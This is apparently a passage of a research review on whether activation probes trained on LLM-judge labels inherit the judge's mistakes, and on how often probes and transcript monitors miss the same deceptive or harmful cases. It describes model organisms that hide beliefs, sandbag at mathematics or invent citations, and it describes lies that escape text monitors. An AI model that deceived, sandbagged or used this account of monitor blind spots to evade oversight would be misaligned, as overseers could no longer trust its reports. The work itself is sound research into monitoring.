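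Most of that improvement came from benchmarks where surface features are misleading. The probe raised accuracy from 78.7% to 89.3% on one such benchmark, but lowered it slightly, from 71.6% to 70.7%, on a safety benchmark. The gap between judge and probe was larger on LLMBar, whose adversarial items make the worse answer look better. Fifty judges averaged 45.6% there, while probes on their activations averaged 84.6%. Length explains part of this gap, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other measured surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The probes had no advantage on two tasks where the judge rated one answer at a time, so that order and relative length could not affect its rating.

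Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had open models solve mathematics problems and then judge their own solutions. They compared the model's probability of answering "yes, correct" with a probe on its activations at the same point, trained on labels from reference answers. If a person reviewed only the 5% of solutions ranked most doubtful, using the probe caught between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors, with a median of 7.4 points. If 100 of 1,000 solutions were wrong, the median gain would be about seven more errors caught in the 50 solutions reviewed. Probes trained on one set of problems did worse on another set than probes trained on that set, but the numerical precision and maximum solution length also changed.

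The third comparison uses safety classifiers, which decide whether text violates a policy. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) trained probes on a classifier's activations to predict whether its verdict matched the policy of the company deploying it. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed. A model that used only word patterns caught between 7% and 56%, at least 21 percentage points fewer than the probe in each combination. The classifier's input contained all the relevant text, so its activations must have held information in a more usable form that its verdict did not reflect.

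Together, these studies make a good case that a judge's activations can contain the information needed to correct its wrong verdict. In each study, the labels came from a trusted source (people, reference answers or the deployer's policy). They differed from the judge's verdicts exactly where the judge was wrong, so training could find whatever distinguished those cases. If the researchers had used the judge's verdicts as labels instead, a good probe would simply have predicted those verdicts, because the judge computes them from the same activations. *Opening LLM Judges* offers some evidence of this. On the adversarial items, applying the model's own output step to each layer, which requires no training, gave the wrong answer at every depth, and human labels were needed to extract the right one.

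Even with correct labels, a probe may detect something other than what its developer intended. Gulati and Wunder warn that a judge's belief about an answer usually matches the truth, so their probe could be tracking either. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) replaced a step in a chain of arithmetic with a wrong result and used a program to compute all the labels. Probes detected the corrupted step with an AUROC above 0.98, but the same probes' scores were close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong.

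### When the hidden state has the advantage

A probe could help most with lies that leave no trace in the text, but whether it learns to catch them depends on the mix of lies in the training set. If the set contains many such lies, the judge will have labeled nearly all of them honest, and the probe will learn to ignore the concealed state when the text looks innocent. The probe has a better chance if the judge could detect most of the lies in the set. In those examples, the visible cue and the concealed state occur together, so the labels fit both equally well.

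In that situation, the usual penalty on large weights decides how the probe divides its reliance between them. Suppose the cue changes one feature of the activations by $s_T$ and the concealed state changes another by $s_H$. The smallest weights that separate the classes are proportional to those sizes, so the concealed state alone moves the probe's score, measured in log-odds, by a fraction

$$\frac{s_H^2}{s_H^2+s_T^2}$$

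of the distance from honest to deceptive. If the cue is twice as large as the state, a lie without the cue moves the score only a fifth of the way, and a threshold at the midpoint misses it. The state must be the larger of the two for the probe to catch the lie. Varying the style of the training transcripts or withholding telltale tokens can help here, because the cue then predicts the label less reliably while the concealed state stays the same.

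It also helps the probe if the judge's errors have no consistent pattern. No cue in the text then predicts which lies the judge misses, so the concealed state is still the best predictor of the judge's labels, and the probe could correct the judge's errors without any gold labels.

A probe is most likely to copy the judge's mistake when the mistake follows from an obvious, recurring feature of the text, such as a calm account of deleted files or an answer that omits the one damaging fact. Linear probes easily detect tone, vocabulary and format. Mistakes that the judge reaches through a long chain of reasoning are harder to copy. But the crossed compliance cases suggest that a probe unable to reproduce such reasoning will also miss many of the cases that the judge gets right that way.

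## When a probe and a transcript monitor miss the same cases

Premise 4 of the inheritance argument is that the transcript monitor makes the same mistakes as the probe's judge. Unless it does, copying the judge's mistakes does not make the probe and monitor more likely to miss the same cases. Most of the evidence on this premise comes from studies in which several language models judge the same items. Researchers who pair a probe with a monitor usually report how well the pair performs, not which cases both missed.

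### The joint miss rate

What matters is whether the two detectors are independent on truly deceptive or harmful cases. Across a mixture of harmful and harmless transcripts, two good detectors agree on nearly everything because both are usually right, and that agreement reveals little about their misses. Suppose the probe misses a share $m_1$ of the harmful cases and the monitor misses a share $m_2$. Their misses are independent if a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely. The joint miss rate is then $m_1m_2$. In general, it is

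$$m_1m_2 + r\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)},$$

where $r$ is the correlation of the misses, with each miss recorded as 1 and each catch as 0. If both detectors miss 10% of harmful cases, the square root is 0.09. The joint miss rate is therefore 1% when $r$ is 0, 5.5% when $r$ is 0.5 and 10% when $r$ is 1.

If the probe and the monitor have different miss rates, the correlation $r$ between their misses cannot reach 1, because the joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two. When the probe misses 5% of cases and the monitor misses 20%, $r$ is at most 0.46, even if the monitor misses every case that the probe misses. Researchers should therefore report the joint miss rate as well, since $r$ can be moderate even when the monitor catches none of the probe's misses.

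Shared difficulty alone creates some dependence. Suppose each detector misses 2% of the cases in an easy half and 18% in a hard half, and that the misses are independent within each half. Each detector misses 10% overall, but the joint miss rate is

$$\tfrac12(0.02^2) + \tfrac12(0.18^2) = 0.0164,$$

or 1.64% instead of 1%. The correlation is only 0.07, but a few very hard cases can raise it much further. If each detector misses 90% of the cases in the hardest twentieth and about 5.8% of the rest, each still misses 10% overall. The joint miss rate is then 4.4% and the correlation is 0.37, although no label was wrong.

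Researchers could measure how much wrong labels contribute to joint misses by pairing the monitor with a probe trained on the judge's labels, pairing it with the same probe trained on gold labels, and taking the difference between the two joint miss rates. This requires many harmful test cases. Ten joint misses among 1,000 cases give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%, which includes both the 1% expected under independence and the 1.64% from the example of shared difficulty.

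### How the judge's mistakes connect the two detectors

If the monitor is the same model as the judge and has the same instructions and information, it will miss the kinds of cases that the judge mislabeled, so premise 4 holds almost automatically. The premise can weaken if the judge had more information than the monitor, as GPT-5 did in the study by Hopkins and colleagues. If the monitor is a different model, even one from the same family, researchers have to measure how much its errors overlap with the judge's.

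Suppose the judge's mistakes are the only connection between the probe and the monitor. In other words, the two detectors miss independently among the harmful cases that the judge gets right, and also among those it gets wrong. The correlation of their misses is then a product:

$$r = r_{\text{probe, judge}} \times r_{\text{monitor, judge}}.$$

The effects described in premises 3 and 4 therefore multiply. Even a probe that copies its judge closely will share few misses with a monitor that errs on different cases from the judge. Suppose the judge and the probe each miss 10% of harmful cases, and the probe repeats half of the judge's misses. The correlation between their misses is then 0.44. If the judge is also the monitor, 5% of harmful cases get past both the monitor and the probe. That falls to 1% if the monitor is a different model that also misses 10% of harmful cases but whose misses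 are uncorrelated with the judge's.

### Language models make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. It starts from an older measure called error consistency:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from their accuracies if their errors were independent. If two detectors each miss 10% of harmful cases, $c_{\text{exp}}$ on those cases is 0.82. If 5.5% of the cases are missed by both, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.91 and $k$ is 0.5, the same as $r$. $k$ and $r$ are always equal when the two detectors have the same miss rate.

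Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They compared each of 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

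Goel and colleagues also found that judges favor models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The judges were assessing correctness rather than deception, but the result is a reason for caution about using a model closely related to the monitored one as its judge or monitor.

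In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

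This measure would always be 100% for detectors with only two possible verdicts, since any two that miss a harmful case have given the same wrong answer. The result therefore shows that models tend to give the same wrong answers, which is only indirect evidence that they fail on the same cases. A developer also may not know whether two models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

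Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured whether language models err on the same items. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label for each of 1,000 items was the majority vote of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these shared mistakes, the models wrongly answered "contradiction", which suggests a systematic error that a probe might learn.

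Kohli then shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. This preserved the link between errors and human disagreement but broke any other connection between the judges, and the average correlation fell to 0.06. Human disagreement therefore explains little of the overlap. Some items may still be hard for language models in particular, and this test does not control for that.

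*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models as judges choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safety, the correlation was 0.60.

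Choosing a judge from another company made little difference to error correlation. Among six frontier models, the average correlation on RewardBench was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a frontier model and a much weaker open-weight model.

Wrong reference labels could account for part of the correlation between accurate judges' errors. Suppose 3% of the reference labels are wrong and two judges have independent true error rates of 5%. Both judges will usually contradict the wrong labels and be marked wrong together, so their measured errors will have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the reference labels and found little change, but they tested this on open-weight judges that were wrong on more than a third of the pairs. Label mistakes make up a larger share of the measured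 errors of a judge that is right 92% of the time.

They also tried to adjust for difficulty, but this barely changed the correlation between frontier models on RewardBench. They measured difficulty by how often the open-weight judges failed, and those judges share few errors with frontier models, so the adjustment may have missed whatever makes a pair hard for a frontier model.

The table combines these correlations with the probe from the earlier example, which repeats half of its judge's misses. It assumes that the judge is a frontier model and that the judge, the probe and the monitor each miss 10% of harmful cases. It also assumes that misses of deception or harm are as correlated as errors in choosing the better response.

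| Monitor | Correlation with the judge's errors | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 1 | 5.0% |
| Another frontier model from the same company | 0.40 | 2.6% |
| A frontier model from another company | 0.42 | 2.7% |
| A much weaker open-weight model | 0.07 | 1.3% |

Replacing the judge with another frontier model therefore removes more than half of the joint miss rate's excess over 1%, and the choice of company hardly matters. The last row is too favorable, because a much weaker model would miss more than 10% of cases. If it missed 34%, the open-weight judges' error rate on RewardBench, the joint miss rate would be 3.8%, higher than with another frontier model. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found more generally that low correlation among monitors barely predicts how much combining them helps.

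### A probe and a classifier trained on the same data

The most relevant comparison involving a probe is in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Anthropic's researchers trained a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with two external classifiers, which are language models fine-tuned to read an exchange. Like a transcript monitor, they see only the text. The larger classifier was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller was about a third of its size.

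The probe and the external classifiers learned from the same pool of synthetic exchanges. The external classifiers used the data pipeline's yes-or-no labels. For the probe, the researchers took about a quarter of the exchanges and replaced those labels with graded scores from another classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4. Premise 1 holds for this probe because a language model scored its training examples. A probe trained on the original labels performed about as well.

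The researchers tested the detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain harmful information. They set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the harmful exchanges, fewer than the smaller of two external classifiers and almost as few as the larger one. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier gave a substantially lower miss rate than either alone. Combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly.

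The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the larger classifier's scores was also lower than the correlation between the two external classifiers' scores. Shared training data therefore did not make the probe rank exchanges the way the classifiers did. This is evidence against a strong version of the inheritance argument, in which shared labels are enough to make detectors fail on the same cases. It is weaker evidence about labels with systematic errors, because the study does not establish how often the synthetic labels were wrong or whether their errors followed a pattern. The probe would have had few errors to inherit if nearly all the labels were correct.

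Rank correlation also doesn't measure joint misses. It depends partly on how the detectors rank exchanges that both flag easily, so two detectors could rank those very differently and still miss the same few cases. If each detector missed 1.4% of harmful exchanges independently, both would miss only about one in 5,000. Checking that prediction requires counting the harmful exchanges that both missed.

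Two features of the test could also make the combination look better than it is. First, the researchers chose the weights for each pair of detectors on the test set, although equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier. Second, language models decided which responses were harmful, so mistakes that these models shared with both detectors would not count as misses, as in the test by McKenzie and colleagues.

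### Why a better ensemble does not show independence

If an alarm from either detector is enough to flag a case, the pair catches more harmful cases than either detector alone, unless one detector misses every case the other misses. When each misses 10% of harmful cases and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the pair misses 5.5%. That is a large improvement, but independent detectors would miss only 1%. Comparisons between the pair and a single detector also have to hold the false alarm rate constant, because using two detectors this way produces more false alarms.

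Averaging two detectors' scores can help even when the scores are strongly correlated. Suppose the scores for harmless and harmful cases follow two bell curves of equal width, and each detector misses 10% of harmful cases at a false positive rate of 1%. The table shows what happens when a developer averages the two scores and resets the threshold to keep the false positive rate at 1%.

| Correlation of the two scores within each class | Misses after averaging |
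|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% |
| 0.8 | 7.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

Even at a correlation of 0.8, averaging removes three of every ten misses. So if an ensemble beats both of its members, their errors are not identical, but it may still miss far more cases than an ensemble of two independent detectors would.

### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade. The probe decides the cases it scores very high or very low, and Flash decides the rest. When the probe passed about 8% of cases to Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either detector alone. The error bars were wide and overlapped, so the improvement is uncertain. The weighted error also depends mostly on false alarms, so a lower value doesn't necessarily mean fewer misses.

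Most of the labels did not come from a judge. Cybersecurity experts labeled the short prompts, and the researchers treated ordinary user traffic as harmless. They generated synthetic multi-turn conversations to be either harmful or harmless, and built the long prompts by placing short ones among large amounts of code. A language model acted like a judge in only one test set, where it verified that the responses were harmful. The cascade therefore shows what a probe can add when its labels are mostly independent of the monitor, but it provides little evidence about inherited errors.

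The separate miss rates suggest that the detectors have different strengths. On very long prompts, the probe missed 3% of attacks and Flash missed 6%. On conversations with several turns, the probe missed 26% and Flash missed 14%. On short attack prompts, each missed 8.58%. Both detectors would miss about 0.7% of these short prompts if their misses were independent and 8.58% if they missed the same prompts, and the separate rates are compatible with either.

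Such a cascade also gives little protection against inherited errors. If a probe had learned from its judge to give one kind of harmful transcript very low scores, the cascade would not send those transcripts to the monitor, even if it would have caught the harm. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* has the same limitation, because an exchange reaches the external classifier only if the probe's score exceeds a threshold. In Anthropic's trial on live traffic, about 5.5% of exchanges reached the external classifier.

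### Giving the monitor the probe's scores

*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) tested more directly whether a probe adds information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet served as the monitor and looked for deception in five datasets, once from the text alone and once with a probe's scores as well. Because the monitor was otherwise the same, any improvement had to come from the scores.

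The probe's scores generally helped the monitor, but on a dataset of code it did better without them. A monitor can evidently give a probe's score too much weight when the probe is unreliable on that kind of text.

By itself, the best probe had a mean AUROC of 0.94 across the five datasets when its score was averaged over the whole response, and it caught 97% of deceptive responses at a threshold set for 1% false positives on control data. Parrack and colleagues found that the probes were good at identifying deceptive responses but poor at identifying the deceptive statement within a response. In one test, adding honest claims to a deceptive answer lowered the average score.

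This probe was trained on contrastive pairs, which are matched honest and deceptive examples. Its labels came from how the pairs were constructed, so it could not inherit a judge's mistakes. Repeating the comparison with a probe trained on the monitor's own labels would directly test the inheritance argument. If that probe's scores helped less, and mainly on cases the monitor already caught, the result would support the argument.

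### Text and internals in a lie-detection competition

Aletheia's Quest, a competition held in July 2026, compared reading text with reading model internals more broadly. Nineteen teams built lie detectors for models with 27 to 120 billion parameters from three families. Much like Hopkins and colleagues, the organizers labeled a reply a lie if it contradicted the answer the model consistently gave without pressure to lie. The test labels therefore did not depend on a judge's reading of the transcript.

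In August 2026, the research group EleutherAI published a retrospective on its entry. Its text-based detector reached a mean AUROC of 0.926, and a version that also used the models' internals reached 0.945. The text-based version used Qwen 3.5 9B, which is much smaller than the models it was checking. Qwen answered the question itself, rewrote the other model's reply as a list of factual claims, and then judged whether the reply was deceptive. The winning team had a similar gap, scoring about 0.95 from text and 0.97 with internals.

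Most of the internal information behind the increase from 0.926 to 0.945 came from showing the monitored model its own conversation, asking whether its final reply had been accurate and honest, and reading the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". EleutherAI used an activation probe only for transcripts that involved tools and contained no factual claim that the judge could check, so the increase doesn't measure what activation probes add. On the harder of the two datasets, adding internal information raised the AUROC for Qwen from 0.872 to 0.932 but lowered it for Nvidia's Nemotron from 0.923 to 0.905.

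The probes were unreliable on new kinds of deception. After the competition, EleutherAI ran five linear probes on varied datasets. Each probe worked well on some datasets, but on at least one other it gave honest examples higher deception scores than deceptive ones. On such a dataset, a probe may catch lies that the monitor misses, but only because the probe is wrong about most examples, and it would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

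The strong results from text may not extend to all deception. Most of the lies in the competition contradicted facts that the judge could check from its own knowledge. EleutherAI points out that an agent on a long task may instead deceive by leaving something out or describing its work selectively, without making a clearly false claim.

A further experiment showed how much a judge can infer from its own knowledge. The researchers chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly in all of five attempts and 60 that it had always answered incorrectly. They paired every question with the same reply, attributed to Gemma, saying that it did not know the answer. This was a false denial for the first group and an honest one for the second. Three judges distinguished the two groups with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76.

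The judges seem to have used their own knowledge as a proxy for Gemma's. Whether Qwen knew the answer to a question predicted whether Gemma did, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Within the questions Qwen could answer, and within those it couldn't, the judges' ability to spot the false denials was not distinguishable from chance. When one model didn't know an answer, the other didn't know it either about 96% of the time, compared with a baseline of roughly 23%.

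A transcript monitor classifies a false claim of ignorance as honest when it lacks the information that the monitored model is hiding. A probe could help most in these cases, but its training labels would be wrong on the same lies if they came from a judge that also lacked that information.

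## Training labels that do not come from a judge

A developer can avoid a judge's blind spots by taking labels from something other than a reading of the transcript, such as the instruction that told the model to lie, evidence of what the model believes, or a few cases that people have confirmed. Premise 1 then fails because no judge assigns the labels. But these sources introduce their own errors, and a transcript monitor would share some of them.

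### Labels fixed by an instruction

The easiest way to get an example of deception is to tell a model to deceive. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research placed each factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after one to be dishonest, then trained a linear probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) calls such pairs the standard training data for deception probes.

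The label always identifies the instruction correctly, but it can still be wrong about deception because the researchers supply the statement and the model never chooses to mislead anyone. As in Kumar's tests, the probe may learn only to recognize the instruction.

The Apollo probe nevertheless did well on more realistic tests. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports an AUROC above 0.96 for it on cases such as a model that conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The probe's developers also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%.

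That second figure may be too high. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute and could reproduce the result only by following the released code where it appeared to differ from the published method. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across ordinary responses, while the published method first averages the scores within each response. With that method, the share of deceptive responses caught on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction changes only the threshold, so the AUROC stays the same.

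The probe also raises false alarms on honest answers and harmless fiction, which suggests that it responds to something broader than strategic deception. A transcript monitor can usually recognize fiction, so there is no particular reason to expect it to make the same mistake.

### Lies told in character

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested how such probes handle role-play. Three language models answered factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A language model filtered the responses, and a researcher then checked all 8,916 in the final dataset. The researcher could catch wrong labels this way but could not restore examples that the filter had wrongly discarded.

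In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could score well by recognizing the character's prompt. The second test removed that cue by placing both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt. The third test paired true answers that disobeyed an instruction with false answers that obeyed it. In one example, the model is told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. The table gives AUROCs for five linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

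| What the training examples contrast | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Scenarios with a motive to be honest or to deceive (Apollo) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest and dishonest replies | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
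| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false answers, some of which obey an order to be wrong | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The fourth probe's performance hardly changed when both answers followed the same prompt, probably because its training data had the same design. But it did worst on the last test, which suggests that it had learned to detect obedience instead of honesty. The fifth probe is the researchers' own, trained partly on true answers that disobey an instruction. Its perfect score on the last test is therefore unsurprising, and its result on role-play is better evidence that adding those answers helped.

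Some of the apparent failures on role-play depend on whether a character's false claim is a lie, which is disputed. The test counts it as a lie because the normal assistant believes the claim is false. The sum of 7 and 6 involves no such dispute, and a transcript monitor could easily check it.

### How the wording of the instruction matters

The instruction's wording largely determines which lies a probe detects. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance and the factual statements for 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction accounted for 71.0%.

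Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote pairs of instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and partial truth. The probe with the standard instruction had a mean AUROC of 0.689 across ten test datasets. The best single alternative reached 0.721, and choosing the best specialized probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. The improvement was largest on a part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs, where AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697.

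The 0.797 figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each specialized probe by its score on the same test data. When they chose a probe on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other, it ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The choice is therefore not just luck, but a developer has to know which kind of deception to expect. On generated examples of 16 kinds of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of them.

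The instruction used in training can lead a probe to detect the wrong thing, as one of the researchers' examples shows. A model plays a Boeing spokesperson who is allowed to omit information to protect the company. Asked whether Boeing knew about a software problem before two crashes, the model answers truthfully. The standard probe flags the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with an instruction about overt lies does not. The researchers suggest that the standard probe may classify the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

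Linear probes trained on part of each test dataset reached at least 0.993 on the rest in nine of the ten cases. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the classes, although some of it may have been specific to each dataset. With instruction labels, systematic errors can come from the wording of the instructions instead of from a judge. A monitor that reads transcripts is less likely to share these errors with the probe, because they don't come from misreading a transcript.

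### Labels fixed by what the model believes

Labels based on evidence of what the model believes are closer to the definition of a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: a fact stated earlier in the conversation, the model's answer when it has no reason to lie, and training that required the model to learn the fact. They trained their own probe mainly on the first kind, because the label then holds for any model that reads the conversation.

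Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 honest and dishonest responses, uses the second kind in several of its datasets. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes one of these datasets, in which a model answers multiple-choice questions about biosecurity and cybersecurity inside a harmful request. The answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts the belief the model showed beforehand. A monitor reading the transcript is given only the final answer, so the label contains information the monitor lacks.

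Information from outside the transcript seems to have mattered in another Liars' Bench dataset, where the lies depend on what the model knows about hazardous subjects. *The Geometry of Lies* reports that a language model that read the transcripts was the strongest detector on the benchmark overall but could not detect these lies. Two probes trained on other data also failed, while a probe trained on the benchmark's own labels succeeded. This supports the idea that labels from outside the transcript can teach a probe to detect lies that a language model reading the transcript misses, although the probe may have relied on a cue that exists only in this benchmark.

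Belief labels can also be wrong. GPT-5 changed about a quarter of those that Hopkins and colleagues had derived from models' behavior. Cooney and colleagues used a language model without safety refusals to check the multiple-choice questions behind the harmful-request dataset. The model flagged 20% of the questions as having a wrong reference answer and another 10% as having several correct answers or none. Manual spot checks found a similarly high error rate.

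On Llama 3.3 70B's responses, the checking model disagreed with the reference answer in 13% of the samples labeled honest and 34% of those labeled as lies. Models may change their answers more often on ambiguous questions, which could explain the difference because the labeling procedure treats a change as evidence of lying. Such labels could mislead a probe trained on them, but a monitor that reads one answer at a time would not make the same error.

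Asking the model what it believes may not produce reliable labels. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to hidden traits on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, while two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers study lies that come from training by building model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular flaw. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they are supposed to lie about. A model trained to deny something may have learned only to give the denial, without believing what it denies.

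They therefore built 13 new model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One group acts on a belief about the user's gender but denies having it. For example, a model in this group uses feminine forms when translating into French because it has reasoned that the user is female. When the user asks directly about their gender, it reasons that it should hide this knowledge and replies that it doesn't know. Other models secretly underperform at mathematics or invent citations.

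Claude Opus 4.7 wrote about 2,000 questions for each model organism, and GPT-5.5 edited the responses used for training. To verify a belief, the researchers discarded any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of it. If a language model rather than a person applied that criterion, the selection of lies for the data again depended on a judge.

Verifying lies by reading a model's reasoning favors lies that a reader can detect. As Cooney and colleagues point out, proving that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection. A lie that leaves no trace in the reasoning drops out of the data, so it can't be used to train a probe or be counted as a miss in a test. A monitor that reads the reasoning would miss the same lies. The researchers reduced their dependence on the reasoning by adding tasks that required the belief only indirectly. The newer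 of the two gender-secret models acted on its belief in 78% of these cases, and the older in 60%. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems.

The study compared four detectors. The first, GPT-5.5 Pro, read each transcript, including the reasoning but not the system prompt. The second was the Apollo probe. The third, the Did-You-Lie probe, read the activations at the model's yes-or-no reply when the model was asked whether it had just lied. The fourth asked 50 unrelated questions and classified the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

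When the researchers told 31 open-weight models to lie, all four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between performance and capability of 0.41 to 0.71. But the last three did much worse on the lies that came from training. The table uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Chance is 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
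|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

GPT-5.5 Pro reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. The Apollo probe did almost no better than chance at its threshold, but its AUROC of 0.75 shows that its scores still partly separated lies from other responses. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses, and that threshold transferred poorly to the model organisms.

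When the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the same gender secret through its prompt, the Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85. Its weaker performance on the model organisms therefore seems to come from the training that instilled the secret. The Apollo probe performed at chance on both the prompted model and the model organisms. No judge had labeled the probes' training data, so these failures are not inherited errors. The probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues built later succeeded in the same setting, so the activations do hold a usable signal.

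### A few trusted examples

If a probe needs only a handful of confirmed cases, a developer could pay people to check each one carefully instead of using a judge. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on one to ten positive examples and many negative ones. They trained some probes to detect spam, with 1,750 ordinary emails as negatives, and others to detect dishonest answers in MASK, with 340 honest answers as negatives.

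Using all the negatives worked better than using equal numbers of each class, raising the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of positives caught rose by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on MASK. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC barely changed. The gains also transferred poorly to text-message spam, where probes trained on one to ten spam emails and all the negatives had a slightly higher AUROC but caught 3.1 percentage points fewer positives.

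A developer could take the negatives from ordinary traffic without checking them all. If 0.1% of 1,750 supposedly honest transcripts were deceptive, about two would have the wrong label. Tyagi and Heimersheim weighted the classes equally when training their linear probes. If the developer did the same with ten confirmed positives, each positive would count 175 times as much as a negative, so two mislabeled negatives would do little harm.

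The positive examples matter much more. Ten of them can't cover many kinds of deception, and they are likely to show kinds that someone has already noticed. If a transcript monitor found them, the probe learns only from cases the monitor can catch. The probe could then miss the same lies as the monitor, even if every label is correct.

Generating more examples helps only a little. Tyagi and Heimersheim used GPT-4o mini to write additional spam. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples, but increasing the positives 10- or 20-fold made the probes worse, apparently because they began to fit the generator's style. Some of the generated messages were nearly identical.

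Spam is also a much easier concept than strategic deception. A small set of gold labels can reduce the need for a judge in training, but it can leave developers with too few positives to measure how often the probe misses. A probe that caught all ten lies in a held-out test set could still have a true miss rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Votes among several judges

A developer who still needs thousands of labels may have several judges label each transcript and take the majority verdict. Suppose three judges each miss 100 of 1,000 deceptive transcripts. If their misses are independent, two or more judges will miss the same transcript in only about 28 cases, so the majority verdict misses nearly three-quarters fewer transcripts than a single judge does.

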